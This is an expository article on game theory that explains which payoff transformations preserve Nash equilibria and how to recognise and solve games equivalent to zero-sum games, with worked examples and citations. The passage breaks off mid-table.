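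The payoff (*x* − *y*)², with both numbers between 0 and 1, meets Glicksberg's conditions but not Sion's. It is continuous, but the maximiser's good choices of *x* can lie near both ends of the interval and not in between, so they do not form a convex set. With pure strategies, the maximiser can guarantee only 0, because the minimiser can match any *x*, while the minimiser can keep the payoff to at most ¼ by choosing *y* = ½. By Glicksberg's theorem, these two guarantees must be equal when the players can use mixed strategies. The maximiser can guarantee an expected payoff of ¼ by choosing 0 and 1 with equal probability.

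Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, require only that payoffs be bounded, but they change the definition of a mixed strategy. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means that if one splits an event into an infinite sequence of parts, the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the whole. Khan and colleagues require this only for finitely many parts. A player can then put probability 1/5 on being "just below ½" without putting any on any single number below ½. With such strategies, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, including Wald's game and Sion and Wolfe's.

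It is debatable whether this solves the original games. Aspect and Ewerhart say that it does not. They note that if both players are "just below ½", it is unclear who wins, and the expected payoff can depend on which player's probabilities one averages over first. Khan and colleagues reply that this problem does not arise for equilibria that are limits of equilibria in finite versions of the game. Their worked examples include a zero-sum game whose equilibria have different payoffs, so restoring equilibria in this way does not guarantee a single value.

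## Which payoff changes leave incentives unchanged?

When two players divide ten dollars, subtracting ten dollars from one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives. Other payoff changes also leave incentives unchanged, even when the resulting game looks nothing like a zero-sum game. These changes preserve every equilibrium, but they can remove the guarantee that comes with a minimax solution.

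### Shifts and positive affine transformations

A shift adds to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on what the other players choose. Suppose someone promises the row player ten dollars whenever the column player picks Left. The row player cannot influence the column player's choice, so the promise is no reason to prefer one row to another. Two games are strategically equivalent if they differ only by shifts.

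A positive affine transformation shifts each player's payoffs and multiplies them by a positive number, which may differ between players. For example, one player's payoffs can be stated in cents and the other's in dollars. Some authors also call games "strategically equivalent" when they differ by rescaling.

For two players, let the matrix *A* hold the row player's payoffs and *B* the column player's. The transformed payoffs are

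*A′* = *αA* + **1***c*ᵀ and *B′* = *βB* + *d***1**ᵀ,

where *α* and *β* are positive numbers and **1** is a column of ones. The vector *c* has one number for each column of the game, and **1***c*ᵀ is the matrix in which every row equals *c*. Adding it raises all the row player's payoffs in column *j* by *c*ⱼ. In the same way, *d***1**ᵀ raises all the column player's payoffs in row *i* by *d*ᵢ.

If the players use mixed strategies *p* and *q*, the row player's new expected payoff is

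*p*ᵀ*A′q* = *α*(*p*ᵀ*Aq*) + *c*ᵀ*q*,

because the probabilities in *p* add up to 1. The last term does not contain *p*, and *α* is positive, so the row player ranks all strategies against *q* exactly as before. The same calculation works for the column player. Every best response therefore stays a best response, and the equilibria stay the same too. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, writes out the proof for any number of players, with one shift for each combination of the others' choices.

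*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) proves the same result using a player's gain from switching strategies. The shift is the same before and after the switch, so it cancels and the gain is multiplied by *α*. The result also covers approximate equilibria, because if no switch gains the row player more than *ε* in the old game, none gains more than *αε* in the new one. In a game with two strategies each, every player has four payoffs. Two shifts and a rescaling remove three of the four degrees of freedom for each player, so two numbers describe the incentives in a game with eight payoffs.

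### The running example, transformed

In the running example, the row player receives 2 and −1 in the first row and −1 and 1 in the second, and the column player receives the negatives. Multiply the column player's payoffs by 3. Then add 1 to the row player's payoffs under Left and 4 under Right, and add 7 to the column player's payoffs in the Top row and 4 in the Bottom row. The result is:

| | Left | Right |
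|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 3, 10 |
| Bottom | 0, 7 | 5, 1 |

The two players' payoffs now add up to 4, 13, 7 and 6 in the four outcomes. If the column player picks Left with probability 2/5, Top gives the row player 3, and Bottom gives 3/5 × 5 = 3. If the row player picks Top with probability 2/5, Left gives the column player 2/5 × 1 + 3/5 × 7 = 23/5, and Right gives 2/5 × 10 + 3/5 × 1 = 23/5. Both players are indifferent, so these mixtures are still an equilibrium, now with expected payoffs of 3 for the row player and 23/5 for the column player.

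In the zero-sum game, the row player's equilibrium strategy guaranteed the equilibrium payoff. In the new game, that strategy yields only 1.2 if the column player picks Left, whereas always playing Top guarantees 3. The column player's equilibrium strategy now guarantees 3.4, while picking Left with probability 3/5 guarantees 4.6. Each player can still guarantee the equilibrium payoff, but only by playing a strategy other than the equilibrium one.

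Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes how much each strategy guarantees but not which strategy guarantees the most. Adding an amount that varies with the opponent's choice can change which of those choices is the worst case, and therefore which strategy guarantees the most.

Shifts can also make a player's payoff differ between equilibria, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. In von Stengel's game with rows (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), the column player can either always pick the first column or mix evenly between the other two, and the row player gets 1 in both equilibria. If we add 5 to the row player's payoffs in the first column, the row player gets 6 in the first equilibrium and still gets 1 in the second. The equilibria remain interchangeable and still form a convex set, because these properties depend only on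 which strategy pairs are equilibria.

Comparisons of efficiency change as well. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than another. In the transformed example, if the row player mixed evenly and the column player always picked Right, they would get 4 and 5.5, and both would be better off than in equilibrium. Shifts can also remove a conflict between individual and joint interests. Subtract 3 from each player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever the other player cooperates:

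| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting still gains each player exactly 1, whatever the other does, but mutual defection is now the best outcome for both.

### Safe play and equilibrium play

John Harsanyi called games like the transformed example "unprofitable" because each player's equilibrium payoff is no more than the player can guarantee. He thought that rational players should choose the safe strategies in such games, and Robert Aumann also found it hard to see why they would play the equilibrium. But safe play is not stable. A column player who expects Top gets 10 from Right instead of 4.6, and a row player who expects Right gets 5 from Bottom instead of 3.

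Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, study people who see the world as zero-sum and therefore always choose the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. They ask whether, in games that are not zero-sum, these people do worse than they would by playing an equilibrium.

Their first theorem says that for any equilibrium of a finite two-player game, there is a strategically equivalent game in which that equilibrium gives the same payoffs and each player has a pure strategy that guarantees their equilibrium payoff. For each player, the construction takes a pure best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy and shifts the player's payoffs against each opponent action so that this response always yields the equilibrium payoff. In the running example, Top gives the row player 2 against Left and −1 against Right, and the equilibrium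 payoff is 1/5. Subtracting 9/5 under Left and adding 6/5 under Right makes Top yield 1/5 in both cases. The equilibrium payoff does not change, because the shifts average to zero when the column player picks Left with probability 2/5.

Shifts can even reverse which kind of play does better. The table below gives the row player's payoffs in two of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's symmetric games. Multiplying the first game's payoffs by 4 and adding 14, −4 and 0 to the three columns gives the second.

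| Own strategy | First game, against x, y, z | Second game, against x, y, z |
|---|---|---|
| x | 7, 9, 0 | 42, 32, 0 |
| y | 4, 8, 7 | 30, 28, 28 |
| z | 8, 4, 3 | 46, 12, 12 |

The two games have the same incentives and therefore the same single equilibrium, in which each player picks x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each. But two players who both play their safest strategy do better than at the equilibrium in the first game and worse in the second. In the first game, the equilibrium gives each player 5.75 on average, and the safest strategy, which picks y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8, gives each 6.125. In the second, the equilibrium gives each player 29 on average, and the safest strategy, which always picks y, gives each 28.

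Safe play can beat equilibrium play for both players in many games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that if both players randomise in an equilibrium and one has at least three strategies, suitable payoff shifts produce a game in which a pair of safe strategies beats that equilibrium for both players by any margin. They also show that games in which safe play beats every equilibrium exist exactly when both players have at least two strategies and one has at least three, and that small changes to the payoffs generally preserve this ranking. The opposite ranking is equally robust and needs only two strategies each. Across all symmetric three-strategy games with ranked payoffs, they found that neither rule did better overall. Their results therefore refute the claim that zero-sum thinking always makes people worse off, but do not show that it usually makes them better off.

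### Why other changes fail

A transformation can preserve the order of a player's payoffs and still change the player's incentives. Cubing the row player's payoffs in the running example gives rows (8, −1) and (−1, 1), in the same order as before. The row player is now indifferent when the column player picks Left with probability 2/11 instead of 2/5, so the equilibrium changes.

Economists use increasing transformations of payoffs to describe attitudes to risk. Suppose the row player has three rows, paying (9, 0), (0, 9) and (4, 4). The third is never a best response, because against any mixture of columns one of the other two pays at least 4.5 on average. Taking square roots, which makes the player risk-averse, gives (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2), and the third row is now the best response to an even mixture. Rationalizable strategies are those that players might choose if they all reason about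 each other's rationality. *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (2016) proves that the set of these strategies can grow but not shrink when players become more risk-averse, and can shrink but not grow when they become more risk-loving.

Multiplying by a positive number that varies with the opponent's choice also fails to preserve incentives. Doubling the row player's payoffs under Left alone gives rows (4, −1) and (−2, 1). Top is still better against Left and Bottom against Right, but the column player's equilibrium probability of Left falls from 2/5 to 1/4. Marris and colleagues show that the new equilibrium can be found by dividing each of the column player's old probabilities by the factor for that column, which gives 1/5 and 3/5, and then rescaling them to add up to 1.

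In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, Tewolde and Conitzer (2024) consider transformations that apply a function to each payoff separately. The functions can differ between players and cells and need not be continuous. They prove that if such a transformation preserves the equilibria of every game of a given size, it must be a positive affine transformation. Tewolde had already proved this in the 2021 paper.

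1. Start with a game in which every payoff is the same number *z*. Every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and this must still be true after the transformation. So within a column, the functions for different rows must give the same result at *z*. As *z* could be any number, each column has a single function *h*ⱼ.
2. Now let the column player's payoffs all be 0, with any payoffs for the row player. The equilibria are then exactly the pairs in which the row player chooses a best response. The transformation preserves these pairs, so it preserves the row player's best responses.
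3. Pick two columns, *j* and *k*. Let the first row pay *z* in column *j* and *w′* in column *k*, and let every other row pay *w* and *z′*. Against an even mixture of the two columns, the first row is a best response exactly when *z* − *w* ≥ *z′* − *w′*. After the transformation, the condition is *h*ⱼ(*z*) − *h*ⱼ(*w*) ≥ *h*ₖ(*z′*) − *h*ₖ(*w′*). The two conditions must agree for all numbers, so equal differences in payoff remain equal, whatever the column and the starting level, and larger differences remain larger.
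4. Raising a payoff by a given amount therefore always raises the transformed payoff by the same amount. An increasing function with this property is a straight line, and its slope *α* is the same for every column. Only the constant can vary, so *h*ⱼ(*z*) = *αz* + *c*ⱼ, which is a rescaling plus a shift.

The theorem concerns transformations that preserve equilibria in every game, so it does not imply that two particular games with the same equilibria differ by a positive affine transformation. Tewolde and Conitzer give the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a variant in which the column player gets 1 instead of 3 for defecting against a cooperator. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of both games, but in the variant the column player's best response to cooperation is to cooperate. The theorem also excludes transformations in which the change to a payoff depends on the whole table.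 For example, greatly lowering the payoffs of every strictly dominated strategy would preserve the equilibria of every game. Transformations that add or remove strategies or players are also excluded.

Checking whether two games differ by a positive affine transformation is easy because it only requires solving a system of linear equations and inequalities. Checking directly whether two games have the same equilibria is much harder. Ye Du proved in 2008 that an efficient general method for two-player games would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. Tewolde and Conitzer proved the same for checking whether two three-player games have the same best responses.

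### Weighted potential games and best-response equivalence

Potential games can be defined by the same payoff changes. A weighted potential game has a function *f* and a positive weight for each player, such that when one player alone switches strategy, that player's payoff changes by their weight times the change in *f*. Subtracting the row player's weight times *f* from the row player's payoffs leaves an amount that does not change when the row player switches rows, so it is a shift. The row player's payoffs are therefore a multiple of *f* plus a shift, and the same is true of every other player. Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, describe weighted potential games as the games obtained from common-interest games by positive affine transformations. In a potential game all the weights are 1, so shifts alone are enough. The shifted Prisoner's Dilemma above is a common-interest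 game, and its shared payoff is the number of defectors minus 1.

Multiplying the column player's payoffs in Coordination by 3 gives a game that needs weights. The players get 1 and 3 if they meet and nothing if they do not. Suppose that, starting from (Left, Left), the row player switches to Right, the column player follows, the row player returns to Left and the column player does the same. The gains are −1, 3, −1 and 3, which add up to 4. An exact potential would require a sum of 0, so none exists, just as in Matching Pennies. With weights of 1 and 3, the original Coordination payoff serves as *f*.

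Many arguments about potential games use only the players' best responses, and Morris and Ui ask which games have the same best responses as a common-interest game. They compare three relations between games. The strictest requires the games' payoffs to differ by a positive affine transformation. Better-response equivalence requires the games to agree, for every belief about the opponents, on which of any two strategies is better. Best-response equivalence requires them to agree only on which strategy is best for each belief.

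Better-response equivalence is looser mainly because of dominated strategies. In a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator but 5 by defecting against a defector, and the column player's payoffs are unchanged. No weights make this a weighted potential game, because a common *f* would require the column player's gain from defecting to vary with the row player's choice, and it does not. But both players still prefer to defect whatever they believe the other will do, so the game is better-response equivalent to the common-interest version above. If no strategy is strictly dominated, then apart from exceptional coincidences in the payoffs, two games are better-response equivalent exactly when they differ by a positive affine transformation.

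Best-response equivalence admits more games even without dominated strategies. Morris and Ui use a symmetric game with these payoffs for each player, where *x* and *y* are positive:

| Opponent's choice | Payoff from strategy 1 | Payoff from strategy 2 | Payoff from strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | 0 | −2*y* |
| 2 | −*x* | 0 | −*y* |
| 3 | −2*x* | 0 | *y* |

Strategy 1 beats strategy 2 only if the opponent is likely enough to pick 1, and strategy 3 beats strategy 2 only if the opponent is likely enough to pick 3. Neither condition depends on *x* or *y*, and they cannot both hold. Whichever of 1 and 3 beats 2 therefore also beats the other, so the size of the payoff difference between 1 and 3 never affects which strategy is best, and all these games have the same best responses. If *x* = *y* = 1, subtracting 1 from each player's payoffs when the opponent picks 1 or 3 gives a common-interest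 game, with a shared payoff of 0 if the players match, −1 if they are one step apart and −3 if they are two steps apart. If *x* and *y* differ, no positive affine transformation turns the game into a common-interest game, but it still has the same best responses as the common-interest game above.

In general, again apart from exceptional payoffs, two games are best-response equivalent if the same pairs of strategies can tie for best and, for each such pair, the payoff differences in one game are a positive multiple of those in the other. The multiple can vary from pair to pair. In the game above, the multiple is *x* for strategies 1 and 2 and *y* for strategies 2 and 3. A positive affine transformation, by contrast, uses a single multiple for all of a player's strategies. Games with diminishing returns, in which a player's strategies have a natural order and the expected payoff rises up to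 some point and then falls, typically allow the multiple to vary.

Some zero-sum games are not equivalent to any common-interest game, even under the loosest of the three relations. A game with the same best responses as a common-interest game has a pure equilibrium at the cell where the shared payoff is largest. Matching Pennies and the running example have no pure equilibrium, so turning them into common-interest games requires a change that alters best responses, such as reversing the sign of one player's payoffs.

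## Which games are equivalent to zero-sum games?

Shifts and rescaling can turn a zero-sum game into a table whose payoffs add up to a different number in every cell, as in the running example. A test for whether a table is equivalent to a zero-sum game must therefore be unaffected by both kinds of change. A short calculation is enough, but game theorists first approached the problem through the players' preferences.

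### Strictly competitive games

A two-player game is strictly competitive if, for any two pairs of mixed strategies, the row player prefers one pair exactly when the column player prefers the other. No pair of strategies is therefore better for both players than another. Every zero-sum game is strictly competitive, and so is the game of dividing ten dollars.

In their 1957 textbook, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa considered only zero-sum games when they discussed strictly competitive ones, on the grounds that every strictly competitive game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Aumann made this claim explicit in a 1987 survey, writing that a two-player game is strictly competitive exactly when its payoffs sum to zero "for an appropriate choice of utility functions". He neither proved this nor explained which choices are appropriate. Some later authors repeated the claim without proof, while others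 treated strictly competitive games as a larger class than those equivalent to zero-sum games.

*A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) proves that in every strictly competitive game, the column player's payoff in each cell is a constant minus *λ* times the row player's payoff, where *λ* is positive and both *λ* and the constant are the same for all cells. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant therefore makes the game zero-sum.

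Under expected utility theory, two people with the same preferences over all lotteries have the same payoffs up to a positive factor and a constant. The theorem would follow easily if the players' opposed preferences covered every lottery over the cells, but players who randomise independently cannot produce every lottery. For example, they cannot reach (Top, Left) half the time and (Bottom, Right) the other half. The combinatorial proof uses only independent mixtures. Let *A* hold the row player's payoffs and *L* the column player's losses. Strict competition then means that *A* and *L* rank all pairs of mixed strategies in the same order.

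1. *A* and *L* have their largest entries in the same cells. Otherwise some cell would contain the largest entry of *A* but not of *L*. Moving from there to a cell where *L* is largest would raise the column player's loss without raising the row player's payoff, which contradicts strict competition. The same argument works for the smallest entries.
2. If *A* is constant, so is *L*, and the proof is complete. Otherwise, rescale each matrix and add a constant to it so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1. This does not change any ranking. Let *D* be the new *L* minus the new *A*. By step 1, *D* is 0 in every cell where *A* is 0 or 1.
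3. Suppose *D* is not 0 everywhere. Pick the cell where *D* is furthest from 0, and call its entry there *d*. The entry of *A* in that cell, *a*, lies strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Take one cell where *A* is 1 and one where *A* is 0. Let each player use their strategy from the 1-cell with probability *t* and their strategy from the 0-cell with probability 1 − *t*. As *t* rises from 0 to 1, the row player's expected payoff moves continuously from 0 to 1, so for some *t* in between it equals *a*.
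5. The row player is then indifferent between this mixture and the cell picked in step 3, so the column player must be indifferent too. The expected loss is therefore *a* + *d*, and the average of *D* under the mixture is *d*.
6. But the mixture gives positive probability to the 1-cell, where *D* is 0, and no entry of *D* is further from 0 than *d*. The average must be closer to 0 than *d*, which is a contradiction. So *D* is 0 everywhere, and the two rescaled matrices are equal.

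*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extends the theorem to infinite games, requiring only that each player's strategies form a convex set and that payoffs be linear in each player's strategy. One of its two proofs uses small finite games. Two pairs of strategies that give the row player different payoffs determine *λ* and the constant. Those two pairs and any third pair all belong to a game with at most three strategies per player. The 2009 theorem applies to that game, so the third pair must fit the same *λ* and constant.

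A strictly competitive game can be turned into a zero-sum game by multiplying payoffs by a positive factor and adding a constant, so a minimax strategy still guarantees the equilibrium payoff. The transformed running example is not strictly competitive, because both players prefer some other pairs of strategies to its equilibrium.

### Comparing only pure strategies

Raiffa's own definition, from 1953, compared pure strategies alone, and this admits more games. Cube the row player's payoffs in the running example and leave the column player's as they were:

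| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 8, −2 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The row player's payoffs in the cells are 8, 1 and −1, and the column player ranks the cells in the opposite order. But if the row player picks Top and the column player picks Left with probability 1/3 and Right otherwise, the row player's expected payoff is 8/3 − 2/3 = 2 and the column player's is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0. Both prefer this to (Bottom, Right), where their payoffs are 1 and −1.

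Adler and colleagues call the pure-strategy class "of no interest", which is a little harsh. As long as nobody randomises, replacing the column player's payoffs with the negatives of the row player's changes no preference. Pure equilibria, if there are any, are therefore interchangeable and give each player the same payoff, as in a zero-sum game. The same conclusion does not follow for mixed equilibria.

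### The four-cell test

Shifts allow more than adding a constant, so zero-sum equivalent games include many that are not strictly competitive. We can recognise them using four-cell differences. For any two rows and any two columns, a player's four-cell difference is that player's payoff at top left, minus top right, minus bottom left, plus bottom right. For the row player, this is the gain from playing the top row instead of the bottom one when the column player plays left, minus the same gain when the column player plays right. If the difference is zero, the gain is the same in both columns.

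A game is zero-sum equivalent if and only if the two players' four-cell differences add up to zero in every such block.

One direction holds because shifts leave all four-cell differences unchanged. A shift adds the same amount to all of the row player's payoffs in a column, and this amount cancels because the column's top and bottom entries enter the four-cell difference with opposite signs. The same happens along rows for the column player. In a zero-sum game the players' four-cell differences are negatives of each other, so the same must be true of any game that shifts can make zero-sum.

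For the other direction, let *s*ᵢⱼ be the sum of the two payoffs in row *i* and column *j*, and suppose that the four-cell differences add up to zero in every block. Apply this to the block made of rows 1 and *i* and columns 1 and *j*:

*s*₁₁ − *s*₁ⱼ − *s*ᵢ₁ + *s*ᵢⱼ = 0, so *s*ᵢⱼ = *s*₁ⱼ + (*s*ᵢ₁ − *s*₁₁).

The sum of the payoffs in row *i* and column *j*, *s*ᵢⱼ, splits into an amount that depends only on the column, *s*₁ⱼ, and an amount that depends only on the row, *s*ᵢ₁ − *s*₁₁. Subtracting the first from the row player's payoffs and the second from the column player's payoffs makes the payoffs add up to zero in every cell, and both changes are shifts. The proof uses only the 2×2 blocks that contain the first row and the first column, so in an *m* × *n* game it is enough to check (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) blocks.

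The resulting zero-sum game is unique up to an additive constant. If two sets of shifts both made the payoffs sum to zero, they would differ by one amount that depends only on the column and another that depends only on the row. These amounts would have to cancel in every cell, so both must be constant. The test therefore recovers the minimax strategies, but the value it produces depends on an arbitrary constant and does not measure what the original players receive.

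The Prisoner's Dilemma is equivalent to a zero-sum game, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The two players' payoffs sum to 4, 3, 3 and 2 across the four outcomes. Because 4 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 0, shifting each player's payoffs by amounts that depend only on the opponent's action can make every sum zero. These shifts cannot make the coordination game zero-sum, because 2 − 0 − 0 + 2 = 4.

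Contests are another example, used by Hwang and Rey-Bellet. Two firms spend money to win a prize, and spending more raises a firm's chance of winning. Each firm's payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its own spending. The chances add up to 1, so the payoffs sum to the prize minus the row firm's spending minus the column firm's spending. This is a sum of a row amount and a column amount, so the contest is zero-sum equivalent whatever rule links spending to the chance of winning. It is not constant-sum, since both firms would be better off if both spent less.

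### The test with rescaling

Turning a rescaled zero-sum game into a zero-sum game may also require multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive factor, which multiplies that player's four-cell differences by the same factor. A game is therefore rescaled zero-sum exactly when there is a single positive number *γ* such that, in every block, the column player's four-cell difference equals −*γ* times the row player's. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by *γ* then gives a game that passes the test without rescaling.

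The transformed running example was:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 3, 10 |
| Bottom | 0, 7 | 5, 1 |

The row player's four-cell difference is 3 − 3 − 0 + 5 = 5, and the column player's is 1 − 10 − 7 + 1 = −15. They do not add up to zero, so the game is not zero-sum equivalent, but −15 is −3 times 5, so *γ* = 3. Tripling the row player's payoffs gives 9 and 9 in the top row and 0 and 15 in the bottom row. The payoffs now sum to 10, 19, 7 and 16, and 10 − 19 − 7 + 16 = 0. Subtracting 10 and 19 from the row player's two columns, and −3 from the column player's bottom row, gives:

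| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | −1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| Bottom | −10, 10 | −4, 4 |

This is the running example again, with all the row player's payoffs multiplied by 3 and lowered by 7.

A game in which each player has two strategies has only one block, so the test is whether the two differences have opposite signs or are both zero. The game with cubed payoffs has differences of 11 and −5, so it is a rescaled zero-sum game even though it is not strictly competitive. In larger games the factor must be the same in every block. A three-by-three game has four independent blocks, and randomly chosen payoffs will almost never give the same factor in all four.

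### Strategically zero-sum games

*Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) defines a class of games by how players rank their strategies instead of by payoff changes. A game is strategically zero-sum if there is a zero-sum game in which, against every mixed strategy of the opponent, each player ranks their own mixed strategies in the same order as in the original game.

Every rescaled zero-sum game meets this condition, since positive affine transformations preserve those rankings. The converse almost holds. Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*, quote Moulin and Vial's theorem as saying that two games have the same rankings if and only if a positive affine transformation connects them. Stated without exceptions, this is false, as an example from *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows:

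| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the example, the row player gains exactly 1 by choosing Bottom, whatever the column player does. The four-cell differences are 0 for the row player and 2 for the column player, which no positive factor can relate. In the zero-sum game where the row player receives 0 and 1 in the top row and 3 and 2 in the bottom row, Bottom is also always better, and the column player's gains from choosing Left over Right are again 1 against Top and −1 against Bottom. Each player ranks their strategies the same way in both games, whatever the opponent does, so the example is strategically zero-sum but not a rescaled zero-sum game.

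Strategically zero-sum games are the rescaled zero-sum games together with some games in which at least one player's ranking of their own mixed strategies never changes with the opponent's choice. If two games give the row player the same ranking against a given column mixture, the row player's payoff differences in one game must be a positive multiple of those in the other. The multiple could vary with the column mixture, but because expected payoffs are linear in the column player's probabilities, it must be constant if the ranking ever changes. If the ranking is fixed, only the size of the row player's gains varies with the column player's choice, and those sizes can be altered freely as long as no gain changes sign or becomes zero. With two strategies, a fixed ranking means that one strategy is never worse than the other.

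A game in which players rank strategies as in a zero-sum game may still lack the minimax guarantee, and moving first can still help a player. In the example, the only equilibrium is (Bottom, Right), which gives both players 0. If the row player could commit to mixing evenly, the column player would be indifferent and could go Left, giving the row player an expected payoff of 2.5 and the column player 0.5. In a zero-sum game, committing to a strategy never gives a player more than the value of the game.

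### Why a mediator cannot help

Moulin and Vial's subtitle describes their class as the games "whose completely mixed equilibria cannot be improved upon". An equilibrium is completely mixed if both players use all their pure strategies with positive probability. The improvement would come from a mediator who draws a pair of strategies at random, with probabilities both players know, and privately tells each player their own strategy. In a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, no player gains by disobeying the recommendation after hearing it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, which Marris and colleagues trace partly to Moulin and Vial, each player decides whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation.

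In Coordination, the completely mixed equilibrium gives each player a payoff of ½. A mediator who tosses one coin and sends both players left or both right raises this to 1. A mediator can improve on any completely mixed equilibrium if the two players' four-cell differences have the same sign on some block. The mediator adds a small probability *ε*, which may be negative, to the block's top left and bottom right cells and subtracts *ε* from the other two. This leaves each player's overall probabilities unchanged, and all of a player's pure strategies earn the same at the equilibrium, so a player who opts out still earns the equilibrium payoff. A player who follows the mediator earns that payoff plus *ε* times their own four-cell difference. Both players therefore gain if *ε* has the same sign as the differences.

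The mediator can also change several blocks at once, and some combination of changes helps one player without hurting the other unless the column player's differences are −*γ* times the row player's, with the same positive *γ* in every block. This is the condition for a rescaled zero-sum game. The fixed rankings that separate strategically zero-sum games from rescaled ones do not matter here, because a player with a fixed ranking uses every strategy only if that player is always indifferent between strategies.

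If neither player wants to opt out of a mediator's arrangement in a rescaled zero-sum game, the arrangement gives the same average payoffs as some Nash equilibrium of the game. In the underlying zero-sum game, the row player must average at least as much as the best reply to the column player's overall probabilities, which is at least the value. By the same reasoning, the column player concedes at most the value. The row player's average is therefore exactly the value, and both players' overall probabilities are minimax strategies. Playing these strategies independently is a Nash equilibrium, and the shifts contribute the same average amount there as under the mediator, since each shift depends on only one player's choice.

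The subtitle needs a qualification for games with many equilibria. Suppose each player decides only whether the other receives a dollar from a third party. Each payoff is a shift that depends only on the other player's choice, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium and the game is zero-sum equivalent. If both players choose with equal probability, each expects 50 cents, and if both choose to give, each gets a dollar. The second outcome improves on a completely mixed equilibrium, but it is also an equilibrium and requires no correlation.

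Whether a mediator can improve on equilibrium payoffs can depend on whether the players must commit to its recommendations before seeing them. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −2 for a loss, the only Nash equilibrium is to play each strategy a third of the time, which gives each player an expected payoff of −1/3. Viossat proved in *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria* that such games have no other correlated equilibrium, so a mediator whose recommendations the players may disobey cannot improve on −1/3. But if the players must commit beforehand, the mediator can draw one strategy at random and recommend it to both. They then always tie and get 0, while a player who opts out still expects −1/3. This coarse correlated equilibrium shows that the game is not strategically zero-sum, which ordinary correlated equilibria could not show.

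### Recognising and solving these games by computer

No one knows an efficient method for finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, and the problem is as hard as any in the complexity class PPAD. Linear programming efficiently finds an equilibrium of a zero-sum game. An algorithm that detects when a game is equivalent to a zero-sum game therefore lets us solve more games efficiently.

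Moulin and Vial's characterisation gives such a method, although they did not analyse its speed. Spirakis and Kontogiannis (2012), in *On mutual concavity and strategically-zero-sum bimatrix games*, worked out that for *m* rows and *n* columns its running time grows like *m*³*n*³. They reached the same class of games from a different direction, through a quadratic program for equilibria:

maximise *p*ᵀ(*A* + *B*)*q* − *u* − *w*, where *u* is at least the payoff of every row against *q*, and *w* is at least the payoff of every column against *p*.

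The program's objective is the players' joint payoff minus the least possible sum of their best-response payoffs. It is never positive, and it is zero exactly at equilibria. The term *p*ᵀ(*A* + *B*)*q* makes the problem hard because it multiplies the two players' unknown probabilities, but it vanishes in a zero-sum game. Spirakis and Kontogiannis asked when suitable weights on the players' payoffs make the program convex, and so efficiently solvable. They called these games mutually concave and found that they are the strategically zero-sum games. The four-cell test offers an explanation, because if the payoff sums split into a row amount and a column amount, the product term reduces to the average row amount plus the average column amount, which is linear. Their method recognises the games in time proportional to *m*²*n* and solves them in time proportional to *n*^3.5, if *n* is the larger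 number.

Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, reduced the recognition time to *mn*, the number of cells. Doubling both players' numbers of strategies multiplies *m*³*n*³ by 64, *m*²*n* by 8 and *mn* by 4.

1. Check whether all of one player's four-cell differences are zero. If so, that player has a strategy that is best against everything, and the game has a pure equilibrium, which is easy to find.
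2. Otherwise, find a block where the row player's difference is not zero, and let *γ* be minus the column player's difference divided by the row player's. If *γ* is not positive, stop, because the game is not a rescaled zero-sum game.
3. Compute *D* = *B* + *γA*.
4. Check whether *D* splits into a row amount and a column amount. To do so, rebuild the whole matrix from one of its rows and one of its columns and compare the result with *D*. If they differ, stop.
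5. Subtract the column amounts from *γA* and the row amounts from *B*. The result is a zero-sum game.
6. Solve it with one linear program.

The algorithm is fast because any single block determines the only possible *γ*, and the comparison in step 4 checks all the other blocks at once. Heyman and Gupta illustrate it with this game:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1, 9 | 6, 13 | 2, 5 |
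| Paper | 1, −1 | 8, 3 | −2, 7 |
| Scissors | −3, 14 | 10, 6 | 0, 10 |

In the block formed by the first two rows and the first and last columns, the row player's difference is −1 − 2 − 1 − 2 = −6 and the column player's is 9 − 5 + 1 + 7 = 12, so *γ* = 2. The rows of *D* are (7, 25, 9), (1, 19, 3) and (8, 26, 10). The middle row is the top row minus 6 and the bottom row is the top row plus 1, so *D* splits as required. Subtracting 7, 25 and 9 from the columns of 2*A* leaves the row player with:

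| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −9 | −13 | −5 |
| Paper | −5 | −9 | −13 |
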